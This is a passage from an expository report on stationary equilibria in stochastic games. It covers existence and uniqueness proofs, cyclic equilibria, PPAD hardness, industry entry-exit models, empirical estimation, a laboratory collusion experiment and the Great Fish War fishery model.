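Setting Tv equal to v gives 3v² − 12v + 8 = 0, whose solutions are 2 − 2/√3 and 2 + 2/√3. The second, about 3.15, is impossible because player 1 can never win more than 2. The value is therefore 2 − 2/√3, or about 0.845, and in the stationary equilibrium each player chooses A with probability 2 − √3.

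Every number in the description of the game is rational, and so is the value of every truncated game (2/3, 17/21 and so on), but the value of the endless game is not. A computer that works with fractions can therefore approximate this value as closely as we like but never reach it. (If δ tends to 1, the value tends to 1. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, recount the general theorem that such limits exist.)

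### More players and mixed interests

Most economic games are not zero-sum. Two firms can both profit from high prices, and villages that share a lake all lose if the fish disappear. In such games the auxiliary one-shot game may have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs instead of a single value, and a tiny change in the guesses can move the players from one equilibrium to another. T is then no longer a well-defined contraction.

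Uniqueness also fails. If two drivers must choose a side of the road every day, "always left" and "always right" are both stationary equilibria.

Even so, at least one stationary equilibrium exists for any finite number of players, as Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964. Their proof uses a fixed point among strategies. Once the others fix their stationary strategies, each player faces a one-person problem. The contraction argument still works for this problem, so each state has a unique best value for that player. The player's best stationary replies are the strategies that choose only among the best actions in each state, with any probabilities.

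These sets of best replies are never empty, any average of two best replies is again a best reply, and the limit of best replies to a converging sequence of strategies is a best reply to the limit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others. It does not show how to find such a profile or how many there are.

Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give another proof, modelled on one that John Nash used for one-shot games. Let x(a) be the probability with which a player chooses action a in some state. Let g(a) be the amount the player would gain by always choosing a there, or 0 if there is no gain. The new probability of a is

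(x(a) + g(a)) / (1 + sum of all the gains in that state).

This rule shifts probability towards actions that would do better, and its output varies continuously with the strategies. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself has a fixed point. At a fixed point, the worst action that a player uses in a state cannot do better than the player's current mixture, so its gain is 0. If any other action in that state had a positive gain, the rule would reduce the worst action's probability. The rule leaves probabilities unchanged at a fixed point, so all the gains are 0. No player can then benefit from a change in a single state, and because payoffs are discounted, no larger change can benefit them either.

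Both proofs use the finite number of states. A stationary profile consists of one list of probabilities per player and state, so with finitely many states it is a point in a finite-dimensional space. Any sequence of profiles there has a convergent subsequence, and payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. Deng and colleagues' bound on how fast their map can change grows with the square of the number of states, so it gives no bound when there are infinitely many. A later section shows that the theorem itself can fail with a continuum of states. Shapley's contraction depends much less on finiteness, since it only compares the largest gap between two bounded lists, which may be infinitely long.

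### Values that go round in circles

Shapley's method can fail to find a stationary equilibrium if we adapt it by solving the auxiliary games for a Nash equilibrium at each step and using its payoffs as the new guesses. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman show this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* with a very simple game that has two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Player 1 decides in state 1, and player 2 decides in state 2. Each can keep the game in the current state or move it to the other state.

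| Decision | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without randomisation, this game has no stationary equilibrium. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send the game back and collect another 3. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 prefers to keep as well, and then player 1 prefers to send. This is surprising because the players move one at a time and have nothing to hide from each other. Shapley had noted that players never need to randomise in zero-sum games where they take turns.

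In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Each player's own state is then worth 4 to that player, whether they keep or send.

If we start from zero and repeatedly update the values, they never approach this equilibrium. They settle into a cycle of five steps. Since each step adds a period to the game, the corresponding play runs through the cycle in reverse:

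| Period of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in state 1 | keep | keep | keep | send | send |
| Player 2 in state 2 | keep | keep | send | send | keep |
| Value of state 1 to player 1 | 5.19 | 5.59 | 6.12 | 6.82 | 6.10 |
| Value of state 2 to player 2 | 4.37 | 4.49 | 4.66 | 4.71 | 4.28 |

After period 5, the cycle starts again. Player 1 sends in period 5 because player 2 will keep the game in state 2 for the next two periods, and player 1 receives 3 in each.

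The cycle arises because a tiny change in the guesses can make the update jump. Near the stationary equilibrium, player 1 is almost indifferent between keeping and sending, so a tiny change can reverse player 1's choice. In state 1, player 2's payoff is 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends, a difference of 2 that discounting cannot shrink.

The cycle is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless game, since no player gains from a single deviation at any date. Zinkevich and colleagues call it a cyclic equilibrium. Its strategies are Markov but not stationary. Including the position in the cycle in the state would make them stationary, but Maskin and Tirole's definition rules this out, just as it rules out including the memory that grim trigger uses.

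The example also shows that the limit theorem of the previous section does not guarantee a unique or stationary limit. The equilibria of the truncated games here have five different limits, one for each starting point in the cycle, and none is stationary.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove a more general result about methods that store only what each action is worth in each state. In games like this one, these numbers do not determine the equilibrium, because another game can have the same numbers and a different equilibrium. They note that a method that also stored the value of each state might avoid the problem. It does in this example, where player 2's equilibrium value in state 1 is 16/3. Since player 2 gets 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends, player 1 must send with probability 2/3.

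Cycles also occur in randomly generated games. Zinkevich and colleagues generated thousands of random turn-taking games and ran 1,000 steps of updating on each. In 99.99 per cent of them, the values settled or entered a cycle of at most 100 steps. Of the games where the values did not settle, 48 per cent had no stationary equilibrium without randomisation; the rest had one, but the method did not find it. In 26 per cent of the largest games with simultaneous moves, none of the methods tested found a stationary equilibrium.

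A three-player game in *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) has only cyclic equilibria. This does not contradict Fink and Takahashi's theorem, because the players do not discount future payoffs.

### How hard it is to find a stationary equilibrium

Computer scientists have asked whether a better method could always find a stationary equilibrium quickly. They usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but this approach does not suit problems that always have a solution. Finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is such a problem, and the complexity class PPAD fits it better. Deng and colleagues show that the problem is not NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most experts doubt.

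PPAD is based on a puzzle called End of the Line. In a network of one-way links, each point has at most one link leading in and one leading out, so the network consists of separate paths, loops and isolated points. We know a point where one path begins, and have to find any other point where a path begins or ends. One must exist, because a path in a finite network has to end somewhere. But the network can have 2ⁿ points, and we have only two small circuits that compute the next and the previous point. With n = 100, following the path one link at a time could take more than 10³⁰ steps. (Finding the end of the particular path we started on is believed to be harder still.)

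A problem is in PPAD if it translates efficiently into End of the Line, PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it is both in PPAD and PPAD-hard. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for PPAD-complete problems.

Finding a stationary equilibrium of an endless game is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game, because an endless game with one state contains the one-shot problem. Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is no harder, since the problem stays in PPAD for any finite number of players and states. Their proof reduces the search for a fixed point of their map to End of the Line. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic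 Games*, prove the same result by a different method.

It was less clear what happens when players take turns. With a single state, such a game is trivial, because only one player ever has a choice. With a fixed last period it is also easy, since backward induction only requires one player at a time to pick the best action. Jin and colleagues nevertheless show that finding a stationary equilibrium of the endless version is PPAD-hard when there are many players. They compare games with a fixed last period, where strategies may depend on the time left, with endless games, where strategies must be stationary:

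| Type of game | Fixed last period | Endless, stationary strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Players move at the same time | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Players take turns | Easy | PPAD-complete |
| Players take turns, with restricted payoffs | Easy | Easy |

In the games in the bottom row, each player receives payoffs in only one state, which that player controls, and these payoffs all have the same sign. Such games have a stationary equilibrium without randomisation, and the players can get close to one by taking turns improving their strategies.

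*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) extends the hardness result to games with two players who take turns and δ = 1/2. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring strategies to be the same in every period, not from extreme patience. When δ is 1/2 and stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first seven periods can change a player's average payoff by less than 0.01. If strategies may depend on the date, backward induction over a few periods is enough to find an approximate equilibrium.

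The proof builds a game whose stationary equilibria solve a logical circuit. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* gives a simpler version, in which each state stands for a point in the circuit. The player who controls the state chooses 0 or 1, and the probability of choosing 1 represents the signal at that point. To make the signal at state v the opposite of the signal at state u, player 1 controls v and player 2 controls u. If player 1 chooses 1 in v, they get a fixed payoff. If they choose 0, the game moves to u, where player 1 gets a payoff of 1 if player 2 chooses 1. Player 1 therefore prefers 0 when the signal at u is high, and 1 when it is low. Other small groups of states act as an "or" gate and as a gate that turns unclear signals into clear ones.

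In that version, the problem is PPAD-hard even if each player can still gain up to about 0.0006 by deviating, measured in average payoffs between 0 and 1. The result does not rule out an efficient method for rougher approximations. It also concerns the worst case, and simple updating worked in many of the random games above.

Daskalakis and colleagues also apply their result to a weaker concept, coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator chooses everyone's actions, possibly at random, and no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. These equilibria are easy to compute in one-shot games. But when players take turns, only one player acts at a time, so the mediator has nothing to coordinate and the concept coincides with Nash equilibrium. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria are therefore also hard to find. Machine-learning systems that learn by playing against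 one another motivate much of this research. For these systems, Daskalakis and colleagues offer an efficient learning method that produces date-dependent strategies instead of stationary ones.

These findings complicate one of Maskin and Tirole's reasons for recommending stationary strategies, which is that they are simple. The strategies are simple to describe and follow, but finding an equilibrium in them may be harder than finding one in strategies that are allowed to change over time.

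### Exact equilibria with two players, and with more

The PPAD results above concern approximate equilibria. An exact equilibrium can be impossible to write in rational numbers, as we saw in Shapley's game, where two players who moved at the same time had to choose A with probability 2 − √3. In October 2025, *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* proved that if two players take turns and all the numbers in the game are rational, the game has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities, and that finding an exact one is PPAD-complete.

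The proof first finds the values and then the strategies. In a state that player 1 controls, player 1's value is that of the best action. Player 2's value depends on how player 1 mixes the actions tied for best, and it can be anything between the lowest and highest values those actions give player 2. We can therefore look for consistent values without knowing the mixture. Once we have them, the probabilities follow from linear equations, as they did when we recovered the 2/3 in Zinkevich and colleagues' game. Finding the values first avoids multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown values, which normally produces square roots.

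With three players, a single mixture has to give the right values to two other players at once, so we can no longer choose those values separately. The paper constructs a three-player game to show that irrational numbers can then be unavoidable. The players sit in a ring, and each in turn either passes the game on or ends it. Everyone gets 0 while the game continues, and the final payoffs depend on who ended it. The game has a free whole-number parameter. When this parameter is 2, the only stationary equilibrium has each player passing with probability about 0.92, a number that involves √2.

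The paper combines such rings and adds a fourth player to show that finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots, such as √5 + √11 + √17, is at most a given whole number. The two quantities can be very close, and no one has found a good limit on how many digits we need to compare. The paper leaves open exactly how hard the problem is with three or more players. Finding an approximate equilibrium of these games is still in PPAD.

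### Payoffs that are not sums over stages

All the arguments so far assume that a player's total payoff is a discounted sum of stage payoffs. Some goals do not fit this form. For example, a patrol may want to divide its time evenly between two sites, in which case no single visit is good or bad in itself.

Convex Markov games, which Gemp and colleagues introduced in 2025, allow such goals. They describe play by how often each state and action occurs, with later periods counting for less:

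λ(s, a) = (1−δ) × Σ δ^t × (probability of state s and action a in period t).

An ordinary average payoff is the sum of λ(s, a) × u(s, a), which is linear in these frequencies. In a convex Markov game, the payoff can be any continuous, concave function of the player's own frequencies. Concave means that the payoff from an average of two sets of frequencies is at least the average of their payoffs. For example, the patrol's payoff could be −(x − 1/2)², where x is the fraction of time it spends at the first site.

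Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, explain why the older proofs no longer work. Without stage payoffs, the usual auxiliary one-shot game cannot be defined, so there is no contraction. Kakutani's theorem does not apply either, because an average of two best replies may not be a best reply. They study a somewhat wider class, in which a player's payoff can also depend on the other players' frequencies, and prove that a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies still exists.

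Their main step is to show that if a player can gain by changing strategy, the player can also gain by making some small change. This requires every state to occur with positive probability. A profile from which no small change helps any player is therefore an equilibrium. To find one, they let each player adjust their probabilities slightly in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. This adjustment is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives a profile that it leaves unchanged.

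Barakat and colleagues also state that some stationary profile is an equilibrium from every initial state, as subgame perfection would require. The patrol is a counterexample. Let p be the probability that the patrol moves from site A to site B in a period, and q the probability that it moves from B to A. With δ = 0.9, a patrol that starts at A divides its discounted time evenly only if p − q = 1/9, to make up for starting there. If it starts at B, it needs q − p = 1/9. No stationary strategy meets both conditions. So for payoffs of this kind, the existence result holds for a given starting point, and a player may want to change plans later.

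### Players who do not see the state

Stationary strategies also require players to know the state. Villages may have only rough estimates of the fish stock, and each may have private information. The players then have to rely on past observations, which accumulate without limit. One standard approach treats the public belief as the new state. This belief consists of the probabilities, given the shared information, of the hidden state and everyone's private information. But the possible beliefs form a continuum, so Fink and Takahashi's theorem no longer applies.

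Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, get back to finitely many states by limiting memory. Their truncation drops the distant past, rather than the distant future as in earlier sections. Players use only the last ℓ pieces of public information and the last ℓ pieces of their own private information. The window of recent public information serves as the state, and an action is a rule specifying what a player does for each possible private window. There are finitely many windows and rules, so the simplified game has a stationary equilibrium.

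Sang and Maheshwari prove that these strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the original game, even against a player who remembers everything. In the notation of this report's earlier bounds, with stage payoffs between −C and C,

ε = 2C(4f + 4δg + h)/(1−δ)².

Here f measures how much forgetting the distant past can distort public beliefs, h does the same for private beliefs, and g measures how much old private information affects what becomes public. If all three shrink to zero as ℓ grows, so does ε.

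In their example, a hidden state changes at random and everyone sees a noisy signal of it. The errors f and h are at most α^ℓ for some α below 1, and g is 0. Suppose signals are right two times in three, and today's hidden state changes the probabilities for tomorrow's by at most 0.25. Then α = 0.5. With C = 1 and δ = 0.9, the bound is 1,000 × 0.5^ℓ, so a window of ℓ = 17 periods brings ε below 0.01. But if each period adds one of four possible pieces of public information, there are about 17 billion windows, so the simplified game is finite but far too large to solve by listing its states.

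The theorem also requires that the players' strategies not affect what public information implies about the hidden state and private information. This excludes many situations in which actions reveal what a player knows. In poker, for example, what a bet reveals depends on how often the player bluffs. Because the theorem concerns Nash equilibrium from the start of play, it does not guarantee that players would carry out their threats after an unexpected history.

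## Competing firms that enter, invest and exit

Economists who study industries usually assume that every firm can see the state, and they use stationary equilibria to predict how a market will develop. Ericson and Pakes (1995), in *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, introduced the standard model. Each firm has a quality level, a whole number that measures its product against the alternatives outside the industry. In every period the firms compete for customers, and each firm's profit depends on its own level and its rivals'. Each firm then either leaves and collects a scrap value for its assets, or stays and decides how much to invest. Outsiders can pay an entry cost to join in the next period.

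Investment does not always succeed. If it does, the firm's level rises by one, and if products outside the industry improve, every firm's level falls by one. Many versions of the model assume that an investment of x succeeds with probability x/(1+x). Suppose that δ = 0.9 and that success would make the firm worth 10 more next period. The firm then chooses x to maximise

0.9 × 10 × x/(1+x) − x.

The best choice is x = 2, which gives a two-in-three chance of success. If success added only 1 to its value, the firm would invest nothing. The gain from success is the difference between two continuation payoffs, so it depends on what the rivals do later.

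The state is the list of all firms' levels. A stationary equilibrium specifies, for every state, how much each firm invests, whether it stays or leaves, and what possible entrants do. Each decision must be a best reply to the other firms' strategies. Economists usually also require symmetry, so that firms in the same position behave the same way. Symmetry greatly reduces the number of states to consider. With ten firms and 20 levels, there are about 10 trillion ways to assign levels to named firms, but only about 20 million lists if the names do not matter.

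One can compute an equilibrium by guessing the firms' values and decisions for every list and updating them repeatedly, as in Shapley's method. *A Framework for Applied Dynamic Analysis in I.O* describes a public computer program that does this for payoffs the user chooses and then simulates the industry. As in Zinkevich and colleagues' game with the five-step cycle, the updating is not guaranteed to converge.

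### A market with room for one firm

In the original model, all firms know the scrap value, and a firm leaves when staying is worth less than that. The model may then have no symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose two identical firms decide at the same time whether to stay. Counting continuation payoffs, staying is worth 2 if the rival also stays and 10 if the rival leaves, while leaving pays the scrap value of 4. Each firm does better by choosing the opposite of what its rival chooses, so the two can't make the same choice in a pure-strategy equilibrium.

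There are two equilibria in which one firm stays and the other leaves, but the model has no way to say which firm does which. In the symmetric equilibrium each firm stays with probability q, and both are indifferent:

2q + 10(1−q) = 4, so q = 0.75.

Both firms then stay 56 per cent of the time and both leave 6 per cent of the time. Fink and Takahashi's theorem guarantees that such mixed equilibria exist when there are finitely many states and actions, but these equilibria are awkward to compute in a large industry model.

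In 2010 Ulrich Doraszelski and Mark Satterthwaite solved the problem by making entry costs and scrap values random and private. Suppose each firm's scrap value is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 5, and only the firm itself knows the figure. A firm stays if its scrap value is below a cut-off c, which equals the expected value of staying:

c = 10 − 8q

q = (c − 3)/2

The solution is c = 4.4 and q = 0.7. Neither firm randomises, but its rival still can't predict what it will do. If scrap values instead lie within w of 4, the probability of staying is (6+w)/(8+2w), which approaches 0.75 as w shrinks to zero. The mixed equilibrium is therefore close to how firms would behave if their scrap values differed slightly and were hidden from rivals.

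Private draws restore existence because the probability of staying now changes smoothly with the continuation payoffs, where before it jumped from 0 to 1. A fixed-point theorem then applies, provided that each firm also has a single best investment, as it does when the chance of success is x/(1+x). The draws must be new in each period. If they persisted, a firm's past decisions would reveal something about its current scrap value, and rivals' beliefs would have to be part of the state. (Noise that everyone can see plays a different role, in games with a continuum of states.)

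### Why there can be several equilibria

The private draws do not remove the two asymmetric equilibria. If firm 1 always stays and firm 2 always leaves, firm 1 expects 10 from staying, which is more than any scrap value, and firm 2 would expect 2 from staying, which is less than any scrap value.

These equilibria survive because the firms react strongly to each other. If the rival's chance of staying rises by 0.01, a firm's cut-off falls by 0.08 and its own chance of staying falls by 0.04. That fall is four times the rise that caused it, so a small difference between the firms can grow until one always stays and the other always leaves. If scrap values were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the same rise of 0.01 would lower the firm's chance of staying by only 0.008. The only equilibrium would then be symmetric, with each firm staying with probability 5/9.

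An endless game can have several stationary equilibria even if every auxiliary one-shot game has only one equilibrium. David Besanko, Doraszelski and co-authors showed this in 2010 with a model in which firms learn by selling and sometimes forget what they have learned. Once we fix the continuation payoffs, only one pair of prices is an equilibrium. But those payoffs depend on the prices that firms expect later, and more than one set of expectations can prove correct.

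A simpler example has two firms that take turns to decide whether to leave a market. If the firm whose turn it is stays, both lose 1 in that period. If it leaves, it gets 0 and the other firm gets 10. With δ = 0.9, suppose firm 1 always leaves and firm 2 always stays. When it is firm 2's turn, staying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. When it is firm 1's turn, staying would bring a loss now and another next period before it could leave, or −1.9 in total, so it leaves. Only one firm decides at a time and its best choice is clear, so each auxiliary game has exactly one equilibrium. But the roles could equally be reversed, and then the continuation payoffs would be different. (There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each firm leaves with probability 0.19 when its turn comes.)

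If the game had a fixed last turn, backward induction would pick one of the two pure equilibria. The firm with the last turn would leave on that turn, since it could gain nothing by staying. Its rival would therefore stay until then, so the firm with the last turn would leave at its first opportunity. The endless game has no last turn, so backward induction cannot determine which firm leaves.

*Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (Blevins and Jeong, 2026) reviews earlier results on uniqueness. In the model of learning and forgetting, Besanko and co-authors proved that the equilibrium is unique if firms never forget or always do, and they found several equilibria mainly where learning and forgetting roughly balance. If firms never forget, know-how can only increase, so one can solve the game backwards from the state where both firms have the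 most know-how possible. If know-how can also fall, firms may return to an earlier state, so that state's value depends partly on itself.

A game that moves in only one direction can still have many equilibria if each of its one-shot games has several. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning found hundreds of millions of equilibria in a price-competition model of this kind. Three equilibria at each of 18 successive states would give 3¹⁸ combinations, or about 387 million.

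### Firms that decide at random times

Preventing firms from moving at the same time might eliminate the extra equilibria. Blevins and Jeong study continuous-time games in which each firm can act only at random moments, on average λ times a year, so two firms almost never act at once. These moments also divide the game into stages, which ordinary continuous-time games don't have. At each opportunity, a firm sees new private payoffs for its possible actions, similar to the private scrap values above.

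In the main example, two firms can enter and leave a market, and each earns a steady flow of profit while in it. A payoff t years away is worth e^(−ρt) times as much as one today, where ρ is the discount rate. If ρ = 0.05 and each firm acts once a year on average, the effective discount factor from one decision by either firm to the next is 2/2.05, or about 0.976.

For two firms that act equally often, Blevins and Jeong prove that there is only one stationary equilibrium if

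ρ > √(2cλ(U + λΨ)).

Here U is the gap between the highest and lowest profit flows, and Ψ is the gap between the one-off payments for entering and leaving. The highest density of the difference between the private payoffs from acting and from waiting is c, which is small when these payoffs vary a lot. The proof uses Shapley's contraction argument. In a game that is not zero-sum, a change in one firm's values also changes its behaviour and therefore its rivals' values, so discounting must be strong enough to outweigh this effect too.

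The condition is very strict. Suppose a monopolist earns 2 a year, two competing firms earn 0 each, entry costs 2, leaving pays 1 and each firm acts once a year on average. With the usual logit distribution for the private payoffs, c is 1/4, and the theorem requires ρ above 1.58. At that rate, a payoff a year away is worth about a fifth as much as one today. Yet a computer search finds only one equilibrium in this market even at ρ = 0.05.

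A second theorem gives a more accurate condition for uniqueness but covers fewer markets. It applies to two identical firms that recover their full entry cost when they leave. With logit payoffs, the equilibrium is unique if a competitor's arrival reduces a firm's yearly profit by less than 3.68λ, however patient the firms are.

Blevins and Jeong also searched for equilibria in 100 million versions of the two-firm market, starting from at least 5,000 different guesses in each. They found one equilibrium in 96.7 per cent of the markets and three in almost all the others. The search could have missed some equilibria, and the percentages depend on which markets are sampled. For example, 16 per cent of markets had more than one equilibrium when two firms could not both make a profit, the discount rate was at most 0.05 and firms did not act too rarely.

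Usually, two of the three equilibria were mirror images, each with a different firm in the market most of the time, and the third was symmetric. The symmetric one was nearly always unstable, meaning that repeatedly updating the values leads away from it. Multiple equilibria occurred most often when firms acted at an intermediate rate, because firms that rarely act hardly affect each other and firms that act very often cannot commit to staying.

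### Using observed behaviour to estimate a model

Economists who apply these models to real industries usually do not know firms' entry costs or how much a competitor reduces their profits, so they estimate these numbers from what firms do. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) surveys the methods, many of which describe an equilibrium by the probability of each action in each state. If firms use stationary strategies, economists can estimate these probabilities by counting how often firms enter or leave in each state of the market. They can then use the observed frequencies in place of the rivals' strategies and treat each firm's decision as a one-person problem, without solving the whole game.

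The market with room for one firm shows how this works. Suppose we know that scrap values are spread evenly from 3 to 5 and that staying alone is worth 10, but we do not know v, the value of staying with a rival. We observe that firms stay 70 per cent of the time. The cut-off must therefore be 4.4, which means that

0.7v + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4, so v = 2.

This is correct if all firms use the symmetric equilibrium. But suppose that in half of the markets firm 1 always stays and firm 2 always leaves, and in the other half they do the opposite. In the pooled data, firms stay 50 per cent of the time, which implies a cut-off of 4 and an estimate of v = −2. No firm in any market stays half the time, so the method gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

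Estimation can also go wrong when all markets play the same equilibrium. Blevins and Jeong simulated data from 200 markets with three equilibria, all playing the same asymmetric one, and repeated this 500 times. One method solved the game for each trial set of parameters and assumed that the equilibrium it found was the only one. The other was a two-step method, which began with the observed frequencies. The average estimates were:

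| | Monopoly profit | Effect of a rival on profit | Entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| Solving for one equilibrium | 1.10 | −3.67 | 2.88 |
| Two-step method | 1.98 | −3.96 | 2.02 |

The first method started its search from identical values for both firms, so it could reach only the symmetric equilibrium. It therefore adjusted the parameters to make the wrong equilibrium fit the data.

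Even accurate estimates may not be enough to predict the effect of a new policy, because they do not determine which equilibrium firms will play afterwards. Blevins and Jeong simulated a subsidy for entry in 10,000 markets that had several equilibria. With a subsidy of 1, 53 per cent of the markets still had several. In nearly all of these, how often both firms would be in the market together was the same in every stable equilibrium, but how often firm 1 would be in the market typically differed by 80 percentage points. The first frequency is the same because the two firms are identical and the stable equilibria are mirror images, so it may differ between equilibria when the firms are unequal.

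### A laboratory test

The method also assumes that firms ignore the past, but colluding firms typically rely on it. Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, tested how much this matters. They had students play a game with known payoffs, estimated the payoffs from the students' behaviour, and used the estimates to predict behaviour under different payoffs. They compared these predictions with what people did when the game was run with those payoffs.

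Each participant ran a firm that could be in or out of the market. When both firms were in, each chose a low or a high output, in a game like the prisoner's dilemma. A firm's profit was

A × (1 + own output) − B × rival's output,

where low output counts as 0 and high output as 1. A firm alone in the market earned 2A. Firms then decided whether to be in the market next period. A firm that left received a private scrap value between 0 and 1, and a firm that entered paid C plus a private cost between 0 and 1. The discount factor was 0.8.

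Salz and Vespa set B at 0.6 and C at 0.15, and used three values of A. When A was 0.05 or 0.25, firms could sustain low output by threatening to return to the stationary equilibrium, which raised their payoffs by 451 and 76 per cent respectively. When A was 0.4, the temptation to raise output was too strong for this threat to work. For each value of A, a control version gave both firms the high-output payoffs automatically, so collusion was impossible. In total, 250 students each played 16 games with changing partners.

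Successful collusion is hard to detect from entry and exit alone. While it lasts, firms' actions depend only on the current state, as in a stationary equilibrium, and past play matters only if a firm deviates. An economist who does not see outputs will notice that firms stay in the market longer when they have a rival, and will conclude that competition does them little harm. In simulated data, more collusion lowered the estimates of B but did not affect those of A or C.

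The estimates from the students' data were poor even in the control version. For A = 0.25 they were:

| | True value | Output choice | No output choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The main reason was that participants tended to remain where they were, which Salz and Vespa call inertia. In the control version with A = 0.25, a firm in the market with a rival should have stayed 60 per cent of the time, but participants stayed 77 per cent of the time. They entered an empty market 37 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 50 per cent. Their reluctance to enter led the method to produce a high estimate of the entry cost. Inertia did not fade much with experience.

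Collusion reduced the estimates of B further, but in most cases it made predictions of behaviour only modestly less accurate. Where collusion could be an equilibrium, about half of the participants chose low output in the first period, but only slightly more than a quarter did so with a partner who did the same. Collusion usually broke down quickly, and many participants then behaved much as in the stationary equilibrium. Successful collusion accounted for about 12 per cent of all choices.

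In the published version of *Estimating dynamic games of oligopolistic competition*, Salz and Vespa add that inertia can cause large prediction errors. Inertia violates the assumption that people respond optimally, but their strategies may still be stationary, since they may do the same thing whenever the state recurs. The participants could not communicate, while real cartels usually depend on communication or payments between firms. The experiment therefore supports using stationary strategies for markets where firms collude tacitly, if at all, but provides little evidence about organised cartels.

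### Many firms

As the number of firms grows, the list of levels soon becomes too long for a computer, and it is hard to believe that managers keep track of it. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2011), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, study an approximation in which each firm looks only at its own level and treats the distribution of its rivals' levels as constant. They call the result a stationary equilibrium, but many authors call it a mean field equilibrium, which avoids confusion with the stationary equilibria discussed so far. It consists of a strategy and a distribution that meet two conditions:

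- the strategy is optimal for a firm whose rivals' levels always have that distribution;
- the distribution is the long-run result when every firm uses the strategy.

With 20 levels, a firm now needs only 20 values, however many rivals it has.

The approximation relies on the law of large numbers. If each rival is at a given level with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the share of rivals at that level has a standard deviation of about 0.13 with ten rivals and 0.013 with a thousand. Adlakha and colleagues give conditions under which a mean field equilibrium exists and a firm's gain from tracking its rivals' exact levels shrinks to zero as the number of rivals grows. Under these conditions, the simple strategies are an ε-equilibrium of the game with finitely many firms, and ε is small when there are many firms.

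For this to work, a firm's payoffs and prospects must depend only on how many rivals are at each level, not on which rivals they are. Random shocks must also hit firms independently. In Ericson and Pakes's model, progress outside the industry lowers every firm's level at once, and such a common shock does not average out, however many firms there are.

Very large firms must also be rare. If one firm makes half of all sales, its rivals cannot ignore it, even if there are thousands of them. Earlier work by Weintraub and co-authors imposed this condition on the equilibrium, so it could be checked only after the equilibrium was found. Adlakha and colleagues derive it from the payoffs and the effects of investment, even when a firm's level has no upper limit. They mainly require decreasing returns, meaning that a firm gains less from rising further the higher its level is, so large firms eventually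 stop investing enough to keep growing. In an industry with increasing returns, where success makes further success more profitable, a few firms may come to dominate. The approximation can then be poor, and a mean field equilibrium may not exist.

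## A shared fishery and a saver whose preferences change

A fish stock can be any positive quantity, so Fink and Takahashi's theorem, which needs finitely many states, does not apply to a fishery. But some games of this kind can be solved by hand. The best-known example comes from Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980), written when international disputes over fishing rights were frequent.

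### Two countries and one stock of fish

Two countries fish the same waters. When the stock is x, they choose their catches c₁ and c₂ at the same time. The remaining fish breed, and next period's stock is

(x − c₁ − c₂)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

If nobody fishes, the stock approaches 1. A country that catches c gets a payoff of log c and discounts the future by δ. The countries sell their fish in separate markets, so each affects the other only through the fish it leaves in the sea.

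Suppose that a stock of x gives each country a continuation payoff of A + B log x. In the auxiliary one-shot game, country 1 then gets

log c₁ + αδB log(x − c₁ − c₂) + δA.

At the best catch, one more fish is worth as much today as it would be if left to breed, so 1/c₁ = αδB/(x − c₁ − c₂). The same condition holds for country 2. The two catches are therefore equal, and each is x/(2 + αδB). With these catches, a country's total is a constant plus (1 + αδB) log x. This has to match A + B log x, so B = 1/(1−αδ), and each country catches

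c = x(1−αδ)/(2−αδ).

When αδ = 0.5, each country takes a third of the stock. If one country always takes a third, the other is in effect the sole owner of the remaining two thirds. A sole owner takes a share 1−αδ of the stock, which here is half, and half of two thirds is a third.

If the game has a last period, the countries split the remaining fish equally in that period. B is 1 with one period left, then 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which gives these shares:

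| Periods left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's share of the stock | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.364 | 0.348 | 0.333 |

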